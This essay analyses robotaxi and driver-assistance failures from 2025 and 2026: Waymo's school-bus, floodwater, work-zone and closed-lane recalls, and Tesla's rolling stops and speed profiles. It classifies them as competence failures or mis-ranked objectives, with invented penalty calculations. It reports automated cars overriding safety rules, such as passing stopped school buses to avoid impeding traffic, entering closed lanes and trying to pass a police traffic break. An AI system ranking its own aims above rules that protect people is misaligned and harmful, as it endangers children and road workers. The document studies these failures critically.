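Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December, covers 3,067 copies of its fifth-generation automated driving system. In it, Waymo says it designed the software to avoid getting in the way of "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. It is reasonable to want to keep out of others' way. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Waymo product director Chris Ludwick explained that cars become disruptive when they are too passive.

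On 20 August 2025 Waymo released a software version with a new method for predicting what other road users intended to do, and most of the fleet was running it by the middle of September. With this version, a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo says the software then "reasoned that it should proceed" to get out of the way, though "reasoned" may mean only that it picked the option with the better score. According to Waymo, the features for avoiding obstruction already existed, but they caused this behaviour only once the new prediction method began to trigger them.

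The first known case came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus but drove on before the bus's stop arm had folded back in. In October, engineers investigating a rise in these events found the cause. On 30 October, a safety committee decided not to wait for the next regular software release, and Waymo installed a small, urgent update across the fleet in stages between 5 and 17 November. The company linked the behaviour to 12 traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November. It decided on a formal recall only on 2 December, after its safety board had also considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

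### A wrong prediction or a wrong ranking

The case for calling this a competence failure is that the car would have waited if Waymo's software had predicted correctly. A bus that is loading children isn't about to move, so a car that waits for it doesn't delay it. The software got this wrong, much as Uber's software wrongly predicted where Elaine Herzberg was heading.

But suppose the prediction had been right. The bus has stopped at an awkward angle and its driver will need the space where the robotaxi is standing, but the lights are still flashing because the last child is crossing. The car should still wait. If the software sends the car past the stop arm whenever it correctly detects that the car is in the way, it has a priority error, because it ranks clearing the way above waiting for children to cross. Better prediction would only make it pass the stop arm more reliably.

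A calculation shows how such an error can go unnoticed. The numbers are invented because Waymo has not published how its software weighs the two aims. Suppose the penalty is 100 for impeding a priority vehicle and 60 for passing a stop arm, and let p be the software's estimate of the probability that the car is impeding something.

expected penalty for waiting = 100 × p

expected penalty for driving on = 60

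The car therefore drives on whenever p is above 0.6. Under the old prediction method, p beside a stopped school bus might be 0.05. Waiting then has an expected penalty of 5, so the car waits. If the new method raises p to 0.8, waiting has an expected penalty of 80 and the car goes, even though the penalties themselves haven't changed. Engineers could fix this by bringing p back down, or by raising the penalty for passing a stop arm to 1,000, which would make the car wait even if it were certain to be in the way.

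The same choice in a table, for a car beside a bus with its signals on:

| What the software calculates | Old ranking: avoid impeding others first | New ranking: stay stopped for the bus first |
|---|---|---|
| The car is not impeding anyone | Waits | Waits |
| The car is impeding a priority vehicle | Drives past the stop arm | Waits |

According to Waymo, its cars were in the top left cell until the August release moved some of them to the cell below. Restoring the old predictions would have moved those cars back up, but Waymo moved them to the right instead. It describes the fix as software that "does not prioritize moving to avoid impeding vehicles" over staying still for a school bus with its signals on. The update included other improvements around school buses, perhaps including better prediction, but this change in priorities is the only one Waymo specifies.

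Waymo's choice of remedy shows that it considered the old ranking wrong in itself. It doesn't prove what caused the fault, because engineers often put a safeguard somewhere other than where a fault began. Perhaps nobody at Waymo ever decided that a clear path for the bus matters more than the children getting off it. Most likely, engineers built the two behaviours separately and never checked what would happen when both applied, which is probably how many priority errors arise. Waymo's error also differs from Uber's missing provision for jaywalkers, because Waymo's software already had the rule about school buses, and the car was following it until the aim of keeping the bus's path clear overrode it.

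The right ranking is also not always obvious. If a fire engine comes up behind a car that is waiting for a school bus, a careful human driver might check that no child is in the road and edge forward. As Waymo words its new ranking, its car would stay where it is. Which response is better depends on what people want from the car, and more driving data would not settle it.

The answers to the three questions are mixed. The car had the facts about the bus, since it began to stop, but it misjudged whether it was in the way. With a correct estimate, it would usually have acted as intended, but only because its bad ranking of priorities would not have affected its decision. Better prediction would reduce the harm in ordinary cases and increase it in the rare case where the car really is blocking something.

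Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the new release. Waymo does not say when it added the features for avoiding obstruction, but they were in use for at least some of that distance without any trouble that Waymo has traced to them. Miles without incident are weak evidence about a ranking that the software's predictions almost never test.

### Videos that the explanation does not fit

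In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman doubts that Waymo's explanation covers most of what happened. He writes that in many of the videos the car never visibly stops or even slows, and that in at least one it stops only when it is almost past the bus. Cars that do stop and start again are generally not moving out of the bus's way.

This objection has merit, though less than it first seems to. Waymo's explanation includes cars that were still stopping, and the car in the first known case never came to a halt. If the software calculated early enough that the car was in the way, the car might hardly slow down. Still, a car that approaches and passes at full speed has more probably failed to recognise the signals, which would be an ordinary competence failure.

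A remark by Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, gives this some support. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), he described the recall as a matter of "appropriately slowing and stopping". That wording fits a car that never slowed better than one that stopped and set off again.

Koopman also speculates that the trouble came from a move towards end-to-end learning, which would leave more of the driving to training. Waymo's filing confirms only a change in prediction. Whether he is right matters for classifying the fault, because if training produced the ranking, the written objective might have been sound and the ranking would be a learned goal. Waymo's statement that it designed the software to avoid impeding priority vehicles suggests that people at least wrote that aim down. Only the company could show whether anyone wrote down its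 rank.

### Violations after the fix

On 20 November, three days after Waymo finished installing the hotfix, the city's school district, Austin ISD (2025), wrote to the company about 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Five happened after Waymo had assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that software updates were in place. In one of those, a car drove past a stopped bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo take its cars off the road during the hours school buses run. Pickford, a district police official, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that Waymo refused.

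Waymo was still installing the fix until 17 November, so some of the cars that committed violations that month may have been running the old software, and those violations don't show that the fix failed. The January violations are better evidence, because every affected car had had the fix for about two months by then. Austin's total had reached at least 24. On 19 January a car passed a bus with its stop arm out as children waited to cross, according to Slashdot. The district's figures suggest an improvement, from three violations every two weeks to about one, although the school holidays account for part of the drop.

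Pickford told the Tribune that "the Waymos were not learning." Koopman quotes him as saying that about 98 per cent of drivers ticketed for passing a school bus in the first semester did not get a second ticket. Koopman also calculates that 24 violations by about 200 Waymo cars in Austin is 12 for every 100 cars, compared with something like 1 in 100 for human drivers.

Both comparisons are a little unfair to Waymo. Its cars all run the same software, so a violation by any of them counts as a repeat offence by a single driver who covers the whole fleet's distance. Each car also covers about 650 miles a week, since the fleet drives two million miles with some 3,000 cars, and that is well above what most private cars cover. Allowing for this mileage would narrow Koopman's twelvefold gap, but probably not close it. Pickford's complaint does, however, point to an omission in premise 2. A ticket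 changes nothing in the software until engineers work out which fault led to it, and the ranking was apparently not the only fault.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

The best-documented violation after the fix had little to do with ranking. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students on the other side of an undivided road. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent Waymo's remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Four other vehicles passed the bus before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed.

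The software had stopped the car correctly but could not read the signals with confidence, and a person then gave it false information. With the right information, the car would presumably have stayed stopped. Software that read the signals better would not have needed the person's help. This was a competence failure, and partly a human one. Alignment researchers generally want AI systems to accept human correction, and this car repeated the human's mistake because it did so.

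A more cautious rule would also have prevented it. Koopman suggests, among other measures, treating every stopped school bus as if it were loading, whatever its lights show. The cars would then sometimes wait for a bus that was merely parked, but neither the software nor the agent would have to read the signals correctly. His main demand was that Waymo declare stopped school buses to be outside its operational design domain, the conditions in which it intends the system to work, and keep away from them until it could prove that it had solved the problem. He argues that Waymo put its operations ahead of safety by continuing to run. If he is right, the company had misplaced priorities, which no change to the driving software would correct.

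Waymo seems to have thought recognition was part of the remaining problem. Pickford told the Tribune that in December the company collected data on the Austin district's buses, apparently to help its cars recognise and respond to their signals. If recognition was what remained, the priority error was, unexpectedly, fixed first. Waymo found and corrected it within about two months of the first known case, because engineers could change the bad ranking directly once they had identified it. On that reading, failures to read school bus signals, a skill premise 2 expects to improve with more data, were still causing violations afterwards. Premise 3 still holds, since extra skill or data did not correct the ranking. But an error in the objective is not necessarily harder to fix when people can inspect the objective and rewrite it.

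Federal investigators have not yet determined what caused the later violations. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the remedy was adequate and why incidents had continued. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. By contrast, most of the violations in Austin's figures date from before the fix, so many of the agency's cases must come from other places, from later months or from outside the view of Austin's cameras. Violations did not necessarily become more frequent after the fix, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months and the period since then is far longer.

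Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that outsiders can't work out the rate because NHTSA is keeping the total confidential. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. Its cars may well have improved by then, but those months include the summer holidays, and a car that passes a school bus is unlikely to get a citation if the bus has no camera and no police officer is nearby.

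## Waymo's cars that entered flooded roads and closed freeways

Waymo explained the school bus fault in enough detail for outsiders to debate it. In its filing, the company identified a design feature, the avoidance of priority vehicles, and the software release that began to trigger it. Waymo explained far less about four recalls it filed between May and November 2026, which covered flooded roads, freeway work zones, closed freeway lanes and police hand signals. These recalls are still useful to consider together because Waymo's cars kept driving into closed freeway lanes after the company had reported a fix.

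### Floodwater in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, during heavy rain in San Antonio, Texas, an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Texas Public Radio (2026) reported that the water swept the car into Salado Creek. Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled 3,791 of its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems.

Waymo told NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed." Slowing down makes sense for a large puddle, but it does little good in water deep enough to carry a car away.

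The word "potentially" indicates that the software had detected that the road might be impassable but had not established that it was. A car's sensors can detect the surface of a flood more easily than its depth. Waymo also limits the defect to "higher speed roadways", where the car may slow but not stop. The speed of a road doesn't determine how deep the water on it is, so something else about these roads must have affected the outcome.

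The software may have weighed the risk from the water ahead against the risk from the traffic behind. In an invented example, the penalty for driving slowly through water might be 2 if it is shallow and 100 if it is deep, and the software might estimate a 10 per cent chance that it is deep.

expected penalty for driving on slowly = 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 11.8

Stopping also has a penalty, because a stationary car blocks the lane and another vehicle may hit it from behind. Suppose this penalty is 5 on a quiet street and 20 on a 40 mph road. The car then stops on the quiet street but drives through identical water on the faster road. If its engineers would want it to stop in both places, they have made a priority error by setting one of the penalties wrongly.

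But a competence failure fits Waymo's description just as well. At higher speeds the car has less time to judge the water, so it may have recognised the danger too late to stop. Or the planner may have had no good way to stop in a fast lane. Waymo left the form's "Description of the cause" field blank.

Waymo's first remedy, on the day of the incident, was to use weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. Koopman had proposed much the same for stopped school buses. Such a restriction works whether the fault lies in perception, planning or priorities, so its success doesn't help to decide between these explanations.

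It also left the software's response to floodwater unchanged. NHTSA noted in a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that Waymo had not supplied a final remedy, and required an amended report. Waymo said in a statement quoted by TTNews that it was working on "additional software safeguards".

### Thirteen work zones and an "and/or"

Waymo's next recall, in June, covered 3,871 fifth-generation systems that could drive on freeways without a human driver. It came after Waymo's cars had entered freeway work zones 13 times. Waymo lists these entries in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

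The first six incidents happened in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo says the cars "did not recognize" ramp closure signs and drove past them into work zones that road authorities had scheduled. This is a plain perception failure. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken steps to improve how the cars notice and respond to closures.

On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane and entered stretches with active construction. One passenger, Elliot Slade, said the car "started freaking out" as it neared a lane merge (The Washington Times, 2026). Waymo attributes these entries to the software "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards and/or failing to recognize" the work zone.

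That "and/or" covers at least three different faults.

| What may have happened | Would the car have stayed out if it had been certain about the work zone? | What would correct the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| The software did not recognise the work zone | Yes | Better recognition |
| It recognised the work zone but ranked another hazard above it | No | A different ranking |
| It thought a work zone was possible, but another hazard outweighed that possibility | Probably | Better recognition or a different ranking |

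Only the first is purely a competence failure. The second is a priority error, like the one Waymo described in the school bus cases. The last resembles the case of the box of floor tiles, where a bad weight mattered only because the software was unsure what lay ahead. The seven cars may have had different faults, although they presumably ran much the same software.

Waymo doesn't say what the other hazards were. Slade's account suggests merging traffic, but that is a guess. The omission matters because leaving the lane is sometimes correct, such as when a car drives between two cones to avoid being crushed by a truck. Waymo's word "inappropriately" means that the company had compared the hazards and disagreed with the software's choice. Nobody else can check that judgement without knowing what the cars were avoiding.

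The word "prioritizing" in the filing is also ambiguous. It could refer to a ranking that engineers wrote down or to how a trained model tends to behave. A trained model proposes the trajectories in Waymo's cars, so it could have learned to avoid certain hazards almost regardless of the consequences, even if every written objective was sound. That would be a learned goal rather than a specification error.

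News coverage tended to omit the uncertainty. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* attributed both groups of incidents to a failure to recognise closures. TTNews' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* also reported that the cars had failed to recognise work zones in all 13 cases, but its more detailed account attributed the Bay Area entries to wrong priorities alone. Readers of either article could easily count all 13 entries as evidence for premise 1, although Waymo's wording clearly supports this only for the six in Phoenix.

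### A remedy for every explanation

When Waymo first filed the June recall, it promised only software improvements and "additional operational protocols". In its amended filing of 2 July, it specified that the new software recognises work zones better, gives them a more appropriate priority over other freeway hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. The software also responds better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo may have added this in response to a ride in May. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that on that ride a robotaxi sped through a San Francisco work zone with police in pursuit.

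Waymo also changed its operations to better identify planned work zones in advance and give a car more remote help if it entered one.

Changing all of this together was sensible, since Waymo wanted its cars out of work zones as soon as possible. But if it had changed only the ranking and the entries had stopped, outsiders could have inferred that the ranking was at fault. The combined changes still suggest that Waymo thought the cars' priorities needed correcting, because better recognition alone would have been enough if the cars had only missed the cones.

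Slowing down, one part of the remedy, doesn't depend on identifying the cause. A car that is unsure whether it has entered a work zone can do less damage at low speed, whatever led it there. In San Antonio, however, slowing down under uncertainty was the defect. Whether slowing down is enough depends on what the car may be driving into, so engineers can't rely on a general instruction to slow down when in doubt.

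In May, Waymo's safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company could identify and address the "root causes". Driverless freeway service began to resume on 25 June, so Waymo presumably believed it had done so. Yet the amended NHTSA filing, a week later, still has the "and/or", and its cause field is empty, as it was in the 17 June filing.

### Closed lanes again

After the remedy, Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, according to recall documents described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 6 November, Waymo updated the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the federal filing quoted by Wilkins. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes coned off for construction.

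Two incidents in particular concerned California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reported that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 on 5 November. If all the dates are right, these three belong to the earlier eight, and the cars that entered closed lanes on 9 November are a separate group. In the other incident, on Highway 280, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic.

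On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". The restriction applies to Waymo's permits for carrying the public and for driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The department cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones despite the corrective steps and restrictions already in place, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*.

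Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in the rest of the country as well. It had been offering them in five of its 13 operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles with fifth- or sixth-generation systems, which appears to be its whole driverless fleet.

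Waymo describes the fault behind the first of these recalls as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. Wilkins attributes the phrase to the California department but links it to the federal filing. The phrase has "and" where the June wording had "and/or", and it contains nothing about priorities, so it reads more like a description of a competence failure. But "failing to avoid" may mean only that cars entered closed lanes because they recognised them poorly, or that some cars recognised a closed lane and entered it anyway.

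Waymo said the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries and that it was still developing a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). On 30 November, Waymo still had no final fix and had only decided to keep the cars off freeways.

### An officer the car could no longer see

The other November recall is easier to classify. A Waymo car followed the hand signals of an officer directing traffic at an intersection. Something then briefly blocked the car's view of the officer, and a collision followed. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

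The car had recognized the order but apparently stopped following it once the officer was out of sight. When a passing bus blocks a human driver's view of an officer, the driver assumes that the officer is still there and still wants the car to wait. The Cruise and Uber crashes also involved software that lost track of where a pedestrian was or had been. In all three cases, better use of what the software had already detected would have reduced the harm, so premise 1 fits the hand-signal recall well.

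Engineers still have to decide how long a robotaxi should keep obeying an officer's order. If the officer gets into a patrol car and leaves, a robotaxi that waits for permission will block the intersection. A longer memory or better tracking would not resolve this tradeoff between blocking traffic and moving too soon. In the case behind the recall, though, the officer was hidden only temporarily, and waiting was clearly right.

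### Why the fixes did not last

Waymo corrected its cars' handling of freeway closures three times in 2026, but the cars entered closed freeways again after each correction. They did so in the Bay Area after the steps Waymo took following Phoenix, eight times in October and early November after the June remedy, and three more times after the update of 6 November. Several explanations are possible, and they have different implications for the argument about competence.

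The June fix may not have generalised. Software can learn to recognise the kinds of closures engineers have collected but miss others with different cones, signs or lighting. That would be a competence failure, and the remedy under premise 2 would be more varied data. Waymo's phrase about the later entries begins with recognition, which gives this explanation some support. But cones marked the lanes that cars entered on 9 November, as they had in May, so the later closures weren't obviously unfamiliar.

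Alternatively, the autumn entries may have come from a new fault. A software release after June could have worsened the cars' handling of closures, much as the August 2025 release worsened their behaviour around school buses. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* also noted that June's recall covered the fifth-generation system, whereas November's includes the sixth. If the sixth-generation cars began driving on freeways after June, some of the later entries might be the first time they faced a problem the older cars had already had. To check this, Waymo would need to say which generation was involved in each entry.

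The explanation least favourable to premise 1 is that engineers cannot list all of a car's priorities in advance. Suppose a car must weigh 20 considerations, such as cones, floodwater, school buses, merging trucks and police. Engineers can give each a single weight, but those 20 weights determine 190 pairwise comparisons (20 × 19 ÷ 2), any of which may be wrong. Raising the weight for cones to correct one comparison also changes how cones compare with the other 18 considerations. A car made very reluctant to enter a closed lane may stay in its own lane when it should swerve into the closed one.

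On Highway 280, a Waymo car tried to go around a traffic break, in which patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back while crews clear debris or work on the road ahead. According to Rivers, the car moved briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused on first meeting a traffic break, but slowing down and staying behind because an officer swerving across the road with lights flashing probably doesn't want to be overtaken. Hogan worked this out without having a rule for the situation.

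Hogan concludes that driving is social behaviour as much as rule-following, and that robotaxi companies will have to solve such cases one at a time as they arise. For instance, someone in a car's path might be impersonating an officer, or a real officer might direct the car onto a freeway where it isn't allowed to drive.

A car that fails to infer what an officer wants probably has a competence problem under Christiano's definition, but Narayanan and Kapoor would be more likely to call it misalignment if the car's designers had left its objective incomplete. Which description fits depends on whether the software or the engineers are supposed to work out the missing priorities, and that is changing as companies rely on training for more of the driving.

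The most likely explanation for the closed-lane entries is that the cars recognized closures poorly and the June remedy did not fix this, because it is closest to Waymo's own words. This explanation is a problem for premise 2, which holds that more skill and data correct such failures. Waymo recorded 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The rate per mile could have fallen a good deal, since the fleet may have driven many more freeway miles in the autumn and Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, but the counts do not show that the fault was nearly gone.

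Premise 2 sets no deadline, so a supporter can reply that the next fix will work, and may well be right. But without a limit on the number of attempts, no series of failed fixes could count against the premise.

### What four pages leave out

The flood and work-zone filings are each four pages long, and much of that is administrative detail. Neither contains the records of confidence, candidate paths and scores that an investigator would need to tell which row of the table above applies. They also omit the number of freeway miles driven before and after a fix, and any training records that might show whether a priority was badly written or learned.

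NHTSA could ask for more. In its letter about the flood recall, the agency demanded the missing remedy but did not mention that the cause was missing too. Its immediate concern is whether a company has found a defect and will correct it, and a vague account of the cause may be enough for that.

These filings are also a company's account of its own product. Waymo has reason to describe a defect broadly, so that the recall covers every variant, and little reason to publish how its software weighs one danger against another. Its account may still be true, but a phrase such as "inappropriately prioritizing" is the company's summary of an analysis that outsiders haven't seen, so it is weaker evidence than the NTSB's second-by-second reconstruction of the Tempe crash.

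The NTSB made that reconstruction because someone had died. Waymo reported no collision in any of its 24 recorded entries into work zones and closed lanes, and no comparable public account of them exists. Most detailed evidence about causes therefore comes from severe crashes, in which software has often failed to track a person. If wrong priorities more often lead to near misses and traffic violations, the public record will overstate the share of failures that are competence failures.

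## Cars set by their makers to bend traffic rules

When Waymo recalled its cars over floods and work zones, it left the cause field blank. Tesla filled in that field at length in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), listing seven conditions under which it had designed its cars to roll through a stop sign. The software worked as intended, and the recall removed the feature.

Premise 1 does not obviously cover a car that breaks a traffic rule because its maker wanted it to. Such a car is neither misreading the road nor pursuing an aim its maker did not intend.

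### Tesla's rolling stops

The feature was part of Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and handles junctions while a driver supervises. Tesla classes it as Level 2 (partial automation) on the car industry's scale. At that level, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the driver "remains fully responsible at all times", including for obeying traffic law. Supervised FSD is therefore not an automated driving system like Waymo's, but its engineers face the same choices about which rules to follow and how strictly.

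Tesla introduced rolling stops on 20 October 2020, in software for a limited group of early users. The function let a car roll through an all-way stop, a junction where traffic from every direction has to stop, at up to 5.6 mph. The driver had to have enabled the function, and the car had to be already below that speed, have a good enough view and detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction. Every road into the junction also had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. Drivers enabled the function by choosing a driving profile. InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Now Has Selectable Modes* reports that the "Average" and "Assertive" profiles allowed rolling stops.

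By January 2022 the feature was in 53,822 vehicles. Tesla met NHTSA on 10 and 19 January to discuss it, and decided on 20 January to disable it with an over-the-air software update. The company knew of no crashes or injuries. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "there were no safety issues" because the car just slowed to about 2 mph and continued if the view was clear (Insurance Journal, 2022).

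The answers to the three questions here are yes, yes and no. The software had the facts, at least whenever the conditions really held, and it acted as Tesla intended. More skill at the same objective would have made the car roll through stop signs more smoothly, but no less often. None of the four faults described earlier has this combination of answers, because all four are faults by the developer's own standard.

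The last answer depends on what counts as the harm. NHTSA was concerned about collisions, and better detection would make those rarer, since the danger is that a car fails to detect a cyclist and rolls on. But a full stop gives the driver and the software another second or two to notice the cyclist. By deliberately removing it, Tesla relied more heavily on perception software that it still labelled "beta", and made any competence failure at a junction more dangerous.

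### A profile called "Mad Max"

Tesla later added a more aggressive speed profile called "Mad Max". According to Tesla's release notes, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, it drives faster and changes lanes more often than the existing "Hurry" profile. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a page of Tesla's owner's manual, lists five profiles. The first, "Sloth", is the default and stays under the speed limit. The page also states, "You are driving Model S at all times."

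In October 2025, after drivers reported on social media that Teslas in "Mad Max" mode could exceed speed limits, NHTSA said it was in contact with Tesla to gather more information. It added that "the human behind the wheel is fully responsible" for driving and for obeying traffic law (Claims Journal, *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode*, 2025).

NHTSA had opened a formal investigation of FSD earlier that month, covering about 2.9 million vehicles and 58 reported incidents, 14 of them crashes. It mostly concerns cars that ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent to Tesla in December, does not include speeding in its list of violations. A plausible reason is that NHTSA wants to know whether FSD does things so unexpectedly that the driver has no time to intervene, and a driver who selects "Mad Max" should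 expect the car to go fast.

In the same letter, NHTSA asks for the kind of evidence that Waymo's recall filings lack. For each crash, it wants a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the violation and shows what the software perceived, whether that perception was correct, and what the software planned to do. With those records, an investigator could distinguish a car that failed to detect a red light from one that detected it and went anyway. Some of the cars appear to have stopped at the light before driving into the junction, and either fault could cause that.

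Tesla does not offer "Mad Max" in Europe, but it lets drivers there set a "Speed Offset", a margin by which the car may exceed the limit. Claims Journal (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Swedish Transport Administration recommended voting against EU-wide approval of FSD unless Tesla removed this ability. Officials in Denmark and Estonia, which had allowed the system, pointed out that the driver remains responsible. The safety group ETSC argued in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) that the function was already unlawful.

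In November the Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's request to cut the maximum margin over the speed limit from 50 to 10 per cent, as Afonso reported in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (2026). On a road with a limit of 80 km/h, that lowers the highest permitted speed from 120 to 88 km/h. The software needs no new capability to make this change. EU governments are due to discuss approving Tesla's self-driving technology on 15 December, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026).

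Tesla also runs cars without a supervising driver, so no one can reply that a human driver is responsible for what they do. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, describes a petition alleging that these cars speed past schools. The evidence so far is thin. NHTSA counts three videos and four incidents, with no crashes, in a fleet it puts at about 1,000 vehicles, and it has not yet decided whether to investigate. It is also unclear whether anyone chose this behaviour. The cars may be failing to recognise active school zones, which would be a competence problem, or they may recognise the zones and exceed the limit by a margin that somebody set.

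### Waymo's less polite cars

Waymo, whose cars have no driver to share the responsibility, has also made them bolder. Chris Ludwick, the Waymo product director who said passive cars become disruptive, told The Wall Street Journal in December 2025 that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was "really necessary" for expanding the service in San Francisco, where the streets get busy.

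Overcautious driving can delay passengers and endanger other drivers. One regular passenger recalled sitting for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture from it. A car that stops for no visible reason can also cause a rear-end crash, which was the worry behind Uber's braking delay. A car that blocks a lane leaves the drivers behind it to cross into oncoming traffic to get past.

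People in the San Francisco area noticed the change. In September 2025 a driver followed two Waymo cars that changed lanes together in a tunnel. A pedestrian, Marc Schreiber, had just cleared the front of a Waymo at a crosswalk when it began to accelerate. Another Waymo left a four-way stop with the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. San Bruno police pulled over a Waymo that had made a U-turn in front of a no-U-turn sign.

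These incidents should not all be attributed to deliberate tuning. Ludwick would not discuss individual cases. A Waymo representative apologised to the San Bruno officers through the car's speaker and promised that the company would look into the incident. That car may have missed the sign. Some people also reported cars rolling through stop signs, but Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully.

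Ludwick did confirm one deliberate choice. Waymo's cars now cross a double yellow line to get past a stopped delivery truck, as a person would. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, writes that self-driving cars will reliably obey traffic laws "unless, of course, they are programmed otherwise". In Ludwick's example, though, the car breaks a rule either way, because drivers are not supposed to cross a double yellow line or obstruct traffic.

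Waymo has made its cars more assertive, but they still get stuck. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights on 20 December 2025, many of them froze and jammed major intersections. A reader quoted in Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026) complained the following May that the cars froze at minor obstacles. A single setting for assertiveness would not fix a car that yields too little at crosswalks and hesitates too much at dark traffic lights.

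### The price of crossing a double yellow line

The delivery truck shows how such a choice works as arithmetic, again with invented numbers. Suppose the software expects the truck to stay for 90 seconds. Crossing the line carries a penalty of 60 for breaking the rule. It also adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of a collision, which has a penalty of 1,000,000, so the added risk is worth 10. If w is the penalty for each second of delay, then:

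penalty for waiting = w × 90

penalty for crossing = 60 + 10 = 70

The car crosses the line if the penalty for waiting 90 seconds is greater than the penalty of 70 for crossing, which happens when w is above 70 ÷ 90, or about 0.78 a second. At 0.5 a second, the penalty for waiting is 45, so the car stays behind the truck. At 1 a second, it is 90, so the car crosses.

Better perception and prediction can improve the estimates of two inputs, the expected wait and the collision risk. If the software detects that the delivery driver is climbing back into the cab, it can lower its estimate of the wait from 90 seconds to 20, and the car will then stay put even with delay weighted at 1 a second. But no sensor can measure how much a second of delay should matter compared with crossing a painted line. Somebody has to decide that, including whose delay counts.

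Suppose the engineers set the penalty at 0.2 per person per second. The robotaxi has one passenger, and five drivers are waiting behind it.

| What the engineers count | Penalty for waiting | Penalty for crossing | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passenger's delay only | 18 | 70 | Waits |
| The delay to all six people | 108 | 70 | Crosses |
| The delay to all six, with the collision penalty five times as high | 108 | 110 | Waits |

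The street and the car's skill are the same in every row. The first two rows differ only in whether the engineers give any weight to the people behind. In the last row, they give more weight to a crash, which would hurt people in the oncoming lane who gain nothing from the manoeuvre. An engineer who makes the line a hard rule also makes a judgement, that no delay to anyone could justify crossing it.

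Even one person may not have a settled view of the right weights. Cossette Drossler, a San Francisco resident, told The Wall Street Journal that she rolls through stop signs herself when it is safe, and doesn't want to be stuck behind a Waymo that comes to a full stop on an empty street. But she doesn't entirely trust the cars to judge the risk.

### Whose intentions count

Christiano defines an AI as aligned with H when it is trying to do what H wants, but this definition does not specify who H is. Narayanan and Kapoor refer to the developer or the user. For a car, H could be the company that built it, the person riding in it, or the other people on the street. One can also ask whether the car obeys the law, which is meant to protect all of them.

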